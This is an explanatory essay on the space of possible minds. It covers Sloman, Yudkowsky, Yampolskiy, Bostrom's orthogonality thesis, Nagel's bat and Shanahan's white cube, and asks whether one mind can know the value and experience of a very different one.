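# The space of possible minds, and whether one mind can judge the value of a very different one

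## What is the space of possible minds?

The space of possible minds is the set of all the ways to build a mind, arranged by how similar they are. The phrase comes from the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman. Writers on artificial intelligence also call it mind design space, which the discussion site LessWrong defines as "the configuration space of possible minds". The space includes the minds of humans, dogs and octopuses. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) also includes extraterrestrial intelligence, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every form of artificial intelligence that engineers might build.

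Anyone who judges the value of a mind has a mind that is also in the space of possible minds. A person who asks whether a bat has a good life, or whether a world with conscious machines would be better, reasons with a human brain, and what seems good or bad to that person depends at least partly on what human brains seek and avoid. Whether a mind in that position can reach justified conclusions about the value of a very different mind depends first on what "very different" and "value" mean, and neither meaning is obvious.

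### Sloman's proposal

Sloman made his proposal in a 1984 paper, "The structure of the space of possible minds", which the science writer Philip Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," Sloman wrote, and he listed differences between adults and infants, between cultures, between humans, chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and between all of these and machines. He added that even two identical computers differ if they run different programs.

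Sloman thought it fruitless to look for the line that separates things with minds from things without them. He described a space with "many discontinuities", which is neither a continuum nor a dichotomy. Small steps that each add a little more mind can't lead all the way from a thermostat to a human being, because some changes of design add an entirely new ability. For example, a system that can form two plans and compare them before acting does something that no thermostat can do, however fast or sensitive it is. There are many such breaks in different places, and nothing guarantees that they line up into a single border.

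Sloman wanted both a survey of what different minds can do and an explanation of the mechanisms that produce those abilities. In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) lists some of the properties by which Sloman proposed to divide the space: whether a system can model others, whether it can postpone a goal, whether it has motives about its own motives, and whether anything can reprogram it. Sloman told Ball that his thinking had been "largely ignored". Ball disagrees and reports that several leading AI researchers credit Sloman's paper with a catalytic effect, though he concedes that the mapping has barely begun.

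### Architecture, reward and feeling

The *architecture* of a mind is its parts and how they connect, which determine what it can represent, remember, feel and do. In a later paper, *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, Sloman (2002) argued that when we use everyday words for mental states, we assume an architecture like ours, usually without noticing. In his example from computing, the question of how well a file manager protects files doesn't apply to a computer that has no file manager.

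He then sketched a human architecture in three layers. Reactive mechanisms respond automatically to triggers. Deliberative mechanisms do "what if" reasoning about possible futures. A third layer, which he calls meta-management, monitors and redirects the other two. Different emotions need different layers. Simple fear needs only the reactive layer. Apprehension and relief also need the deliberative layer, since they concern things that might happen or might have happened. If insects have only the reactive layer, they can feel fear in some thin sense but not relief. Grief and humiliation involve a partial loss of control over one's own attention, so only a creature with the third layer can have them.

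Sloman concluded that an ant or a newborn child may be incapable of suffering or contentment if it lacks the machinery behind what we call suffering. Many readers will resist this conclusion, which depends on what machinery suffering requires. Someone who thinks that pain is simple and evolved early will say that the reactive layer is enough, and Sloman himself expected his layers to turn out "grossly over-simplified". Even if the layers are wrong, his general point remains that a word that fits one mind may fit another badly or not at all, and that we need a theory of the other mind's architecture to know which. Sloman observed that physics doesn't have this problem, since all matter shares a single architecture.

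A mind's *reward structure* is the part that marks some states as ones to seek and others as ones to avoid, and that shapes its learning. In an animal, it consists largely of hunger, pain and pleasure, which evolution shaped. In artificial agents that learn by trial and error, engineers choose the rewards. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, give this as one reason to call the agency of such systems derived rather than intrinsic. In the following pages, a mind's *wiring* means its architecture and reward structure together.

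*Valence* is the felt goodness or badness of an experience. Pain, fear and grief have negative valence, while comfort and joy have positive valence. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) describe an experiment in which rats could reach a sugar solution only by entering a cold chamber. The rats tolerated more cold for a sweeter solution, so they were weighing taste against temperature on some common scale. Birch and colleagues treat whether the rats felt this weighing as a separate question. A creature, or a program, might make such trade-offs without feeling anything.

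Phenomenal consciousness is the term for what would then be missing, the property of there being something it is like to be a given creature or to be in a given state. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman calls the notion too ill-defined for science. He argues that a sleepwalker who opens a door must see the handle, which implies that she is conscious, yet she is asleep, which implies that she is not. He would replace the single question about consciousness with many questions about particular capacities. Defenders of the notion can answer that the puzzle shows only that "conscious" has several everyday senses, and that the sense they care about, whether it feels like anything to be her, is still clear enough to ask about. If Sloman is right, the question of whether an ant suffers becomes several questions about different kinds of pain, and somebody would still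 have to say which kinds matter.

### Three maps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, draws the space of possible minds as nested regions in his essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ too much from one another. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be far cleverer than ours but would still be people as we understand people. A wider region holds the posthuman minds that transhumans might grow into, and the rest of the surrounding sphere holds minds-in-general. The sphere sits within a still larger space of optimization processes, which includes natural selection, a process that designs complex organisms but is not a mind. Yudkowsky wants people to stop talking about "AIs" as if they were one kind of thing. He suggests that any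 two AI designs might be less alike than a human and a petunia, which at least share some very old molecular machinery. He also argues that the number of possible designs counts against claims about all minds, since each design is a possible counterexample.

He groups transhumans by their resemblance to us but posthumans by their origin. After growing for long enough, a posthuman could be stranger to us than a machine that engineers built from scratch to think like a person, but the map still puts the posthuman in the nearer region.

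Yampolskiy starts from materialism, the view that minds are entirely physical, and infers that software could accurately simulate any human or animal mind. He then treats the space of minds as the space of programs that show intelligence when run in a suitable body, real or virtual. Every program is a finite string of zeros and ones, and every such string encodes a whole number, so each mind has its own number. Minds are therefore countable, meaning that one could in principle write them out in a list. The list would be infinite, because one can copy a mind whose favourite number is N and change the copy's favourite number to N + 1. Yampolskiy takes that single difference to be enough to make the copy a different mind, and one can repeat the step indefinitely.

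Making the list is harder than proving that it exists. It would require checking whether each whole number encodes a mind, but Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out any general procedure for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs do. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on the test. But he also proves that there are infinitely many minds by adding longer and longer delays between computational steps. If the test works by running the program, any time limit would exclude nearly all of those slow minds.

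The assumption that minds are programs has wide support but is not settled. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey in which experts estimated how likely it is that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. The median answer was 90 per cent and the most common was 100. Doubters said that experience might require a biological substrate. Yampolskiy's argument requires all minds to be programs, and even full agreement among the experts would support only the claim that some could be. A mind that depended on the exact values of continuously varying quantities might have no finite description and so no number.

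Yampolskiy argues that there are minds no human can fully understand. A human mind has a finite number of possible states and other minds have far more, so by the pigeonhole principle a human mind can't have a separate state for each of theirs. The conclusion is true if full understanding requires that kind of one-to-one match. It is much less worrying than it sounds, because nobody understands a friend or a dog in that sense, and people can still notice when a dog is miserable.

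Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy both stress how small a region humans occupy in the space of possible minds, but this smallness deserves some suspicion. All humans who ever lived make up a finite set, and any finite set, however varied its members, is a vanishingly small part of an infinite one. We therefore can't infer how unusual we are from being few among infinitely many, because that depends on which differences between minds matter.

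The third map tries to say. A morphospace, in the biology of fossils and anatomy, is a space whose axes are traits of organisms, so that one can see which combinations occur and which do not. Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues (2017), in *The Morphospace of Consciousness*, built one with three kinds of complexity as its axes. Autonomous complexity concerns self-regulated action, such as an animal's arousal or a bacterium's retreat from a toxin. Computational complexity concerns the integration of information across cognitive tasks. Social complexity concerns what arises from the dealings of many agents with one another, such as language and norms. One formula defines all three:

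C = I(whole) − Σ I(part)

Here I(whole) is the information that the system generates as a whole, and the sum is the information that its parts would generate separately. Complexity is I(whole) minus the sum, so a system of unconnected parts has zero complexity, however many parts it has.

Arsiwalla and colleagues took the first two axes from medicine. Doctors grade patients with disorders of consciousness by wakefulness and awareness, which do not always occur together. A patient in a vegetative state, for example, is awake but unaware. Arsiwalla and colleagues replaced wakefulness with autonomous complexity and awareness with computational complexity. The social axis rests on the theory that consciousness is for dealing with other agents whose intentions one cannot see, so someone who rejects the theory has no reason to keep the axis. The human brain is the benchmark and has the highest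 score on every axis, which is convenient for comparing existing systems but leaves no room for a mind that exceeds ours on any of the three.

### Neighbours

None of these maps measures how far apart two minds are. That would require a rule that gives a number for every pair of minds, and there is no agreed rule. Yampolskiy's numbers can't provide the distance, because the same program gets two quite different numbers when it is written in two programming languages. Solé and colleagues call their spaces "non-metric", meaning that they only place systems relative to one another. Yampolskiy also quotes Ivan Havel, who imagined a space with an axis for every conceivable ability. Distance is hard to define in that space because some abilities can be measured on a scale, some allow only "more" and "less", and some are either present or absent. There is no obvious way to add a difference of one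 sort to a difference of another.

One can still ask which minds are close to each other, and check whether the answer holds when the axes change. Solé and colleagues use agency, computational complexity and interaction between agents as their axes. They define agency as the degree to which a system's own choices affect its continued existence. More precisely, it is how much a change in the system's policy for choosing actions changes its expected distance from breakdown, added up over some period. Bad choices can kill an animal, but a program that gives bad answers still exists, and its owners can pause, copy or restart it.

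Birch and colleagues chose different axes, all dimensions of conscious experience: perceptual richness (graded separately for each sense), evaluative richness (how finely a creature registers good and bad), unity at a given moment, integration across time, and selfhood. They reject any overall ranking and think it "barely makes sense" to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus. The grades below are rough, and several are inferred from biology and engineering rather than measured.

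| | Agency | Computation | Interaction | Evaluative richness | Unity | Integration across time | Selfhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | high | high | high | high | high | high | high |
| Octopus | high | middling | low | middling | in doubt | middling | low |
| Honeybee colony | middling | middling | high | no agreed evidence | low | no agreed evidence | no agreed evidence |
| Language model | low | high | low | no agreed evidence | low | no agreed evidence | no agreed evidence |

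We can first compare the minds in the table by agency, computation and interaction, counting one step for each move between low, middling and high. The bee colony is then the closest to the human, at two steps, while the octopus, which lives mostly alone, is three steps away. The language model and the bee colony are four steps apart, and no pair in the table is farther apart.

On the dimensions of experience, the octopus is the closest of the three to us, because it is the only one for which there is much evidence of feeling anything. The hive is further from us here and closer to the language model, because both differ from us in unity. Thousands of bodies share control of a colony, in what *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, calls a "liquid brain", one whose parts keep making and breaking connections as they move about. A language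 model can run many separate conversations at once from a single set of stored numbers. Even the octopus differs from us in unity. About two thirds of its nerve cells lie outside its central brain, according to *Cephalopod Behavior*, which discusses the suggestion that its consciousness may be a "community of minds". Birch and colleagues ask whether an octopus might have two conscious perspectives, or even nine, and answer that current evidence does not settle it.

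Even with the same axes, which minds are closest to ours depends on how we grade them. If we grade the octopus's computation high instead of middling, the octopus is as close to us as the hive. We could also treat the hive as one individual. Arsiwalla and colleagues point out that a bee colony under attack by hornets behaves like a single organism defending its life, and that if a group counts as one entity, its social complexity has to refer to its dealings with other groups. A hive has few such dealings, so its grade for interaction drops to low and the octopus becomes our nearest neighbour. The language model's grade for interaction could rise, since many copies that send one another messages would score higher than one copy that answers one user.

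More data will improve the grades, but this dependence on the choice of axes will remain. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, which applies the five dimensions to crows and their relatives, finds it hard to give precise values on any of them, but finds corvids outstanding in integration across time, compared with both humans and other animals. So anyone who claims that judgement grows less reliable as minds become more distant needs to specify in what respect they are distant. For judgements about how a life feels, evaluative richness looks more relevant than agency. A paralysed patient on life support has very little agency in Solé's sense, because other people keep her alive whatever she chooses, but she may feel as much as anyone.

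### What the value of a mind can mean

"Value" is also ambiguous. A judgment about a mind's value may concern its *welfare*, which is how well or badly things go for it, for its own sake; its *moral status*, which is whether it matters morally in its own right; or whether the world is better for containing it.

Suppose that octopuses can feel pain, and that one lives in a bare laboratory tank with an untreated wound. Researchers are studying its nerves, and their work will lead to a drug that spares many people chronic pain. Life is going badly for this octopus, but it still matters morally, and its misery doesn't make it matter less. Most people would also say the world is better with this octopus in it, because of the drug.

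We can change one fact at a time. If someone treats the octopus's wound and gives it a den, its welfare rises but its moral status stays the same. If a fire destroys the results before anyone can use them, the octopus is no worse off and matters no less, but most of the good it did for the world is lost. If a mechanical model without feelings replaces the octopus and yields the same data, people still get the drug, but on the common view that only a being with feelings can matter in its own right, nothing in the tank has welfare or moral status.

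The three verdicts also require different knowledge. Judging the octopus's welfare requires knowing what is good and bad for an octopus, and how much. Granting it moral status may require knowing only that it can feel. Deciding whether the world is better for containing it requires comparing its life with the lives of others, including some with very different minds. A person could therefore be justifiably confident that octopuses matter without knowing whether a particular octopus is doing well.

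## Is there an argument that every possible mind would accept?

Suppose a person concludes that octopuses matter morally, while a mind built very differently concludes from the same facts that they don't. She could stop worrying that her conclusion depends on how her own mind is built if she had an argument that every mind would accept once it understood it. Yudkowsky denies that such an argument exists on any subject. He gives two reasons in two essays from 2008, and the one based on the physical nature of minds is much better than the one based on the number of possible minds.

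### The little grey man

The physical argument, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, has two premises. The first is that a mind is a physical system that obeys laws, so when it accepts an argument, something in it changes state. Yudkowsky imagines a transistor whose output goes to +3 volts when the mind accepts the argument. The second premise is that for any system that responds to an input in one way, one can specify another that responds to the same input differently. He imagines a near copy of the mind in which, just when the transistor would switch, a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under it and sets the output to −3 volts, so the copy does not accept the argument. This breaks no law of nature, because the grey man was built into the copy. So for every argument, there is a possible mind that would not accept it.

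Anyone who believes in a universally convincing argument has to explain what would stop the grey man. Yudkowsky jokes that a little blue woman, whom nobody built into the system, would have to climb out of nowhere and strangle him. He concludes that whether an argument is compelling depends on the mind that considers it.

Yudkowsky thinks people miss this because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core in every mind that can review the mind's program and reject the bad parts. A good enough argument could then persuade the ghost whatever the program was. But a computer doesn't follow its program the way a servant follows orders, because without the program there is nothing that could refuse. Yudkowsky allows that engineers could build a machine that reviews its own code and hands it back to them, but they would have built the reviewing too. Removing all of a mind's assumptions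 would not uncover a perfectly open-minded judge, because what was left would be unable to reason.

The argument works if every physical system that takes in arguments counts as a mind. Several commenters on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* disputed that premise. One imagined a copy of his own mind attached to a device that resets it whenever it hears a certain question. He would call the copy a mind and the device something external to it, and the grey man looks much like such a device. Flipping one transistor also changes only one output, whereas a mind that accepts an argument normally draws conclusions from it and acts on them. To make a mind that really rejects the argument, the builder would need a grey man at every place where acceptance makes a difference.

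Yudkowsky's general wording allows for that, but how much the mind could still reason depends on the argument. If the builder blocks every step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", the mind will be able to reason very little. If she blocks only the conclusion that octopus pain matters, it can still plan and calculate as before.

Another commenter, Phil Goetz, wanted to reserve the word "mind" for a program that controls an agent and achieves goals in the real world. That requirement rules out many designs, and requiring minds to look after themselves and compete for resources rules out more. Goetz thought it possible that highly intelligent machines would vary less than humans do, though he offered no evidence. A third reader complained that nobody had ever claimed to have an argument that would convince irrational minds. This reader thought the view worth discussing was that some arguments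 would convince any sufficiently rational mind. The grey man refutes that view only if a mind with a grey man in it can be sufficiently rational.

### Five balls from a barrel

Yudkowsky also has an example in which neither mind has a trapdoor. A barrel holds red and white balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws five balls, say putting each one back, and gets four red and one white. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next ball is red, after r red balls in n draws:

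P(red) = (r + 1) / (n + 2)

Here that is 5/7. The rule follows from Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence, if you start by treating every proportion of red balls as equally likely. A mind with a different starting point, or *prior*, can follow Bayes's rule just as strictly and arrive at 2/7.

Yudkowsky doesn't specify that prior, and more than one would fit. A mind might expect a mostly white barrel, as if it had already drawn 1 red ball and 13 white ones. Adding the 5 real draws, it counts 5 red balls in 19, and Laplace's formula gives 6/21, or 2/7. A contrarian mind might instead expect whichever colour has come up less. It uses the number of white balls where Laplace uses the number of red, and gets (1 + 1) / (5 + 2), which is also 2/7. The contrarian is strange, but it assigns a consistent probability to every possible sequence of draws, which is all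 that Bayes's rule requires.

The two minds' predictions diverge with further draws. The table adds a fourth mind, which treats every draw as a fair coin toss and so learns nothing.

| Probability that the next ball is red | After 4 red, 1 white | After 400 red, 100 white |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 71% | 80% |
| Expects a white barrel | 29% | 78% |
| Contrarian | 29% | 20% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% |

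After 500 draws, the mind that expected white balls nearly agrees with Laplace, while the contrarian disagrees with him more than it did at the start. More draws won't help, because the contrarian treats each red ball as a sign that white is due. So evidence can settle some disagreements that come from different starting points, but not all.

### Counting minds

The second reason, which Yudkowsky first gave in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, is that there are so many possible minds. He writes that a claim about all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. The claim that every mind would accept a given argument therefore looks hopeless.

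This reasoning would be good if each mind's chance of rejecting an argument were independent of the others'. If that chance were p for each of N minds, the probability that they all accept the argument would be (1 − p)^N. When N is two to the trillionth, that is practically zero unless p is extremely small.

But the chances are not independent, and some claims about all these minds are true. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program H existed, one could write a program D that runs H on D itself and then does the opposite of what H predicts, running for ever if H predicts that D will stop, and stopping if H predicts that D will run for ever. H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist. This proof covers every mind that is a computer program, so the claim that at least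 one of them can solve this "halting problem" is false, even though it had two to the trillionth chances to be true.

Yudkowsky can reply that he claims only that for almost any "logically consistent" property, some mind has it, and solving the halting problem is not consistent. But someone who believes that every rational mind must accept a certain argument believes that being rational and rejecting it is inconsistent. To find out whether that is so, we have to examine the argument, and the number of possible minds is irrelevant. The grey man example doesn't have this weakness, because it gives a way to build an exception, much as D does.

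We also can't learn which minds are common or likely by counting them. The reference site Arbital repeats the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, and its page *Mind design space is wide* adds that we may still consider what *most* designs are like. "Most" requires a probability measure, a rule that gives each set of minds its share of the total, and there are many such rules. If we count every string of up to a trillion bits equally, more than half of the strings have the full trillion bits and 99.9 per cent are within ten bits of that length, so "most minds" would mean minds about as long as the limit allows.

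SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, points to a very different rule from the theory of AIXI, an idealised reasoner that Marcus Hutter described mathematically. This rule gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so a 10-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit program. Neither rule describes how minds come to exist, because animals descend from other animals by small changes, and engineers start from the machines and data they already have.

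Gyges compares the counting of minds to a creationist argument that useful proteins can't have evolved because nearly all possible sequences are useless. That argument assumes that each new protein is picked at random from all possible sequences, but new proteins are usually variants of old ones that worked. Gyges is criticizing the prediction that artificial intelligence will almost certainly be hostile to us, and not knowing how likely different minds are matters a great deal for that prediction. It matters much less for Yudkowsky's claim that no argument would persuade every possible mind, because that claim needs only one possible dissenter, however unlikely.

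Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) also give no measure when they claim, in *Artificial Fun*, that most possible minds are more intelligent than human minds. They treat minds as algorithms and reason that humans can carry out only a limited number of them. If that is right, humans can't carry out most algorithms, but an algorithm we can't carry out need not be more intelligent than we are. Yampolskiy's own examples of slow minds, with ever longer delays between steps, include an endless number of unintelligent ones.

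Counting can't establish a majority, because Ziesche and Yampolskiy take the set of minds to be infinite. Suppose infinitely many minds are cleverer than ours and infinitely many are not. If we list the two kinds alternately, about half of any long stretch of the list is cleverer than us. If we instead list one cleverer mind after every ninety-nine others, only about 1 per cent is. Both lists contain every mind exactly once. The claim about a majority might be true under some measure, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy don't give one.

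### Truth without universal agreement

Some people have argued that because no argument would convince every possible mind, realism about value is false. Realism about value is the view that some truths about value hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. Chris Hallquist, a contributor to LessWrong, replied in 2013 that mathematics and science have no universally convincing arguments either, and we don't conclude that those fields contain no truths.

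His example from logic is a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts that A is true and that if A is true then Z is true, but refuses to conclude that Z is true. Achilles asks him to accept another premise, that if the first two are true then Z must be true. The tortoise accepts it and still refuses, so Achilles needs yet another premise, and so on forever. Adding premises can't persuade someone who never draws a conclusion from them. The contrarian at the barrel is the tortoise's counterpart in science. Nobody concludes from the tortoise that logic is a matter of taste, or from the contrarian that the barrel has no real proportion of red balls.

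Yudkowsky's conclusion is compatible with this. He says validity and worth can't depend on an argument that would persuade every possible mind, which leaves open what they do depend on.

Timothy Chow of Princeton, quoted in Scientific American's *Is Mathematics, like Science, Pluralistic?*, expects that mathematicians will never agree on exactly which axioms are true. They do agree that whether a theorem follows from given axioms is an objective question. If value is like this, two minds could agree about everything that follows from "all pain is bad" and still disagree about whether all pain is bad. Such agreement would do little to help someone judge the value of an octopus's mind.

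The parallel with science has a limit too. A mind that rejects logic, or that never learns from experience, will do badly at almost everything it tries, so we can expect minds that cope well with the world to agree about a good deal of physics. But a mind might understand physics perfectly and get whatever it wants without caring about anyone's pain. Such a mind would be a more serious problem than the tortoise, because nothing except its values would be obviously wrong with it. We could call it irrational for not caring, but then "every rational mind cares about pain" would be true by definition and would give no independent support for our view of pain.

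### Intelligence and goals

According to the *orthogonality thesis*, such a mind is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the thesis as the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals that it pursues for their own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a machine far more intelligent than any human could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

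Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the orthogonality thesis but grants that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. So he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex for an agent to manage.

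For the rest, he begins with AIXI, which would pursue whatever reward someone gave it. AIXI can't run on any real computer, but we can imagine a being with its powers and some chosen goal that tries to design the best real machine for pursuing that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goals even this designer would fail.

Armstrong's simplest argument uses an "oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions. An ordinary agent with any goal could be connected to the oracle, ask what each possible action would lead to, and pick the one that best serves its goal. The pair would then have the oracle's intelligence and the agent's goal. This argument is hard to resist for goals whose success can be measured. Armstrong also quotes a commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. That joke is a weaker argument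 than it seems, because a chess computer has no idea what hunger is, and the dispute is about minds that understand hunger very well.

Alan Gewirth thought he had an argument that every agent must accept. His *Reason and Morality* (1978), which Armstrong cites, starts from the fact that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being in order to act. Gewirth infers that every agent must claim a right to both. Since an agent makes this claim because it is an agent, consistency requires it to grant the same right to all other agents. The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful. The sand counter needs its freedom and will defend it, but it can treat interference from other agents as an obstacle, like bad weather, without thinking that anybody *ought* to respect its freedom.

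A realist about value may still insist that a fully rational mind would see that suffering is bad and that counting sand is pointless, and would change its goals. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a realist called Roko hoped that a machine might converge on a better way to live than humans can work out. Yudkowsky asked what code would make that judgement and where the code would come from. Roko answered that the machine might develop the code itself as it learned from the world, and that if we already knew the code, the machine would be no smarter than we are. So a realist needs only to hold that some physical processes can detect truths about value, as others detect truths of arithmetic, and doesn't have to believe in a ghost in the machine.

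Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis can hold even if she is right. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, the sand counter could come to believe that its work is worthless and keep counting. If he was wrong, a strong enough desire to count might still outweigh the belief, or the machine might be highly intelligent and never form the belief. It might even be so alien that it has nothing we would call beliefs or desires.

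Bostrom also separates intelligence from any richer kind of rationality. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, the man prefers agony on a Tuesday to a slight ache on any other day. Parfit calls this preference irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner.

If intelligence is meant in this narrow sense, the thesis no longer conflicts with realism, but people can still disagree about how much a superb planner could fail to notice. A machine could predict everything without discovering any truths about value if those truths make no difference to what happens. If they do make a difference, it is hard to see how such a good predictor could miss them, and we are back to Hume's question of whether knowing them would change what the machine wants.

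Bostrom allows that a highly intelligent agent might lack a faculty it needs to grasp moral facts. People might also lack that faculty, or have one that works only for creatures like us, and our intelligence alone would not enable us to find out.

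## Can a mind know what it is like to be a very different one?

A person could have the right values and still misjudge a bat's life, because she doesn't know how anything feels to the bat. If suffering is bad wherever it occurs, she needs to know whether the bat suffers, how badly and for how long. Philosophers disagree about how much of this a human can find out, and about whether, for very strange minds, there is always a fact to find out.

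### The bat

The best-known argument that there is a limit to what one mind can know of another's experience comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?* He chose bats because they are mammals, and few people doubt that mammals have experiences, whereas many are less sure about wasps and flounders. But most bats perceive the world mainly by echolocation. They make rapid, high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to tell the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things around them. No human sense works like this, and Nagel sees no reason to think it feels like any of ours.

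Someone might try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Nagel argues that she would learn only what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Her imagination draws on human experience, and she can't reach the bat's experience by adding to her own, subtracting from it or altering it. Even if she could gradually turn into a bat, nothing in her present make-up would let her imagine the later stages in advance.

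We can form only a "schematic conception" of a bat's experience. From the bat's body and behaviour, we can ascribe general types of experience to it, such as pain, fear, hunger, lust and some kind of three-dimensional perception, but we can't conceive of the specific character that each has for the bat.

For Nagel, a point of view is a type that many individuals can share, so he doesn't think experiences are private to each individual. This is why people often know how other people feel. He expects us to have less success understanding creatures that differ more from us. The relevant difference is in the senses and the nervous system, and it can be larger for some experiences than for others. We may be very far from a bat in perception and much closer to it in fear.

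Nagel seems to think that we can know part of what it is like to be a bat, and that the part we can't know is real. In a footnote to the essay, he says that even to form a conception of a bat's experience we must take up its point of view, and that if we can do so roughly, we get a rough conception. He mentions blind people who detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and who might be able to imagine a little of what sonar is like. Nagel (2024), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, a reissue of the essay as a book, describes what it was like for the bat as something "we didn't and couldn't know". But in a reply to a critic that same year, he complained that she had misrepresented him as thinking we can know *nothing* about it.

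Nagel's essay ends by proposing an *objective phenomenology*, which would describe experiences, at least partly, in terms that creatures incapable of having them could understand. One could begin by trying to explain sight to a person blind from birth. Nagel thinks comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" are of little use, but that the structure of an experience might be easier to convey. For example, a blind person can learn that orange looks more like red than like blue. Nagel admits that she would still be missing something. By 2024 he could point to decades of research on bats as the kind of result he had hoped for.

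### What neuroscience adds

The philosopher Kathleen Akins (1993), in *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, examined research on echolocation to see how much it reveals about a bat's point of view. *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, a detailed critique of her work, describes two kinds of inference she draws from nervous systems. The first is that an animal can't experience what its senses can't detect, so monkeys don't see infrared light. The second is that if an animal can tell red from green, its experiences of the two colors presumably differ.

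Akins then concluded that the bat may have no point of view at all. Many cells in a bat's hearing system respond only to particular features of an echo, such as those that indicate the target's distance. As the hunt goes on, the bat stops collecting information it no longer needs. Akins imagines a tiny pilot inside the bat, the "wingflapper", who steers by reading a few dials. Turning those readings into wing movements takes so little processing that a simple control system could replace the pilot. The bat may therefore never represent a moth or a tree as an object, and Akins doubts that a creature that doesn't represent objects has a point of view. She offers this as a reasonable reading of the evidence, not as a proof.

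The critique has good evidence that bats do represent objects. When a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat continues the final phase of the hunt or goes back one phase rather than starting over, as if it remembered what it was chasing. In one experiment, when researchers put an obstacle in a flight corridor, the bats changed their paths and calls at first and then settled down, presumably because they had added the obstacle to a mental map. Bats also use their eyes. The little brown bat, the species Akins discusses, can make out moving stripes that correspond to objects about 4 millimetres wide.

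Both sides of this dispute link consciousness to representing objects, and no recording from a bat's brain establishes that link. A human sneeze is a reflex, yet it feels like something. A creature that couldn't represent a moth might still be in pain, since pain doesn't obviously require representing its cause. So even if Akins were right about bats and moths, we couldn't conclude that nothing matters to a bat.

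Her method works better for learning how a bat's perception is organised. Simmons, a neuroscientist who has long studied echolocation, reports that bats don't seem to convert echoes entirely into a map like the one vision provides, and that the timing of their nerve cells' responses directly affects what they perceive. A person can understand this without having perceived anything by sonar, so it is a small piece of objective phenomenology. Whether the bat feels any of it is a further question. According to the critique, Akins admits she has no answer to Nagel's puzzle and prefers to set it aside.

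### The white cube

Nagel and Akins both assume that there is a fact about what a bat experiences, if it experiences anything. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) rejects that assumption for minds that are strange enough. He relies on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that we should understand a word by looking at how people use it. On this view, a word for a purely private sensation, which nobody else could check, would have no use. Shanahan infers that our words for consciousness get their meaning from bodies, brains and behaviour, which are public. He isn't claiming that consciousness is an illusion.

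The octopus illustrates his view of how such talk changes. In 2022 the British Parliament passed a law that recognises octopuses as sentient. An expert review had found with high confidence that octopuses meet seven of eight behavioural and neurological criteria for sentience. People who had spent years diving with octopuses had also come to see them as sentient, and neither they nor the reviewers had to experience an octopus's mind to reach that view.

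We may first have to "engineer an encounter" with a stranger kind of being, which means finding a way to interact with it in a shared world and see what it is trying to do. Shanahan imagines that explorers find a featureless white cube on the Moon that gives off heat in a distinctive pattern. Scientists discover that the cube is performing computation. After much study, they work out that the computation consists of two connected processes. One simulates a world of objects in space, and the other controls one of those objects, as a mind controls a body. Engineers then add an object of their own to the simulated world and control it from outside.

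A human can now meet the agent in the cube much as a diver meets an octopus. People can spend time with it, tell others about it and argue about which words describe it, though the meeting doesn't settle whether it is conscious. Shanahan concedes that his story makes such a meeting too easy, partly because he assumes that the agent and the humans operate at roughly the same speed.

Suppose instead that the cube's behaviour is plainly complex but that nobody can ever make sense of it. Nagel would say that there might still be something it is like to be whatever is inside. Shanahan says that the language of consciousness would not apply, and that there would be no hidden fact about whether the thing inside is conscious. If we plotted minds by how human-like they are and how much capacity for consciousness they have, we would find no points where human-likeness is very low and capacity for consciousness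 is above zero. He calls this empty region the *void of inscrutability*.

This seems to make a being's experience depend on our ability to meet it. Human scientists might never get past the first discovery about the cube, while much cleverer visitors from another star go on to meet the agent and conclude that it is in pain. The agent is the same whoever studies it, and it is hard to believe that its pain depends on who succeeds in meeting it. Nagel made a similar point in 1974 about Martians, who might be unable to form any conception of human experience. They might conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be us, but we know they would be wrong.

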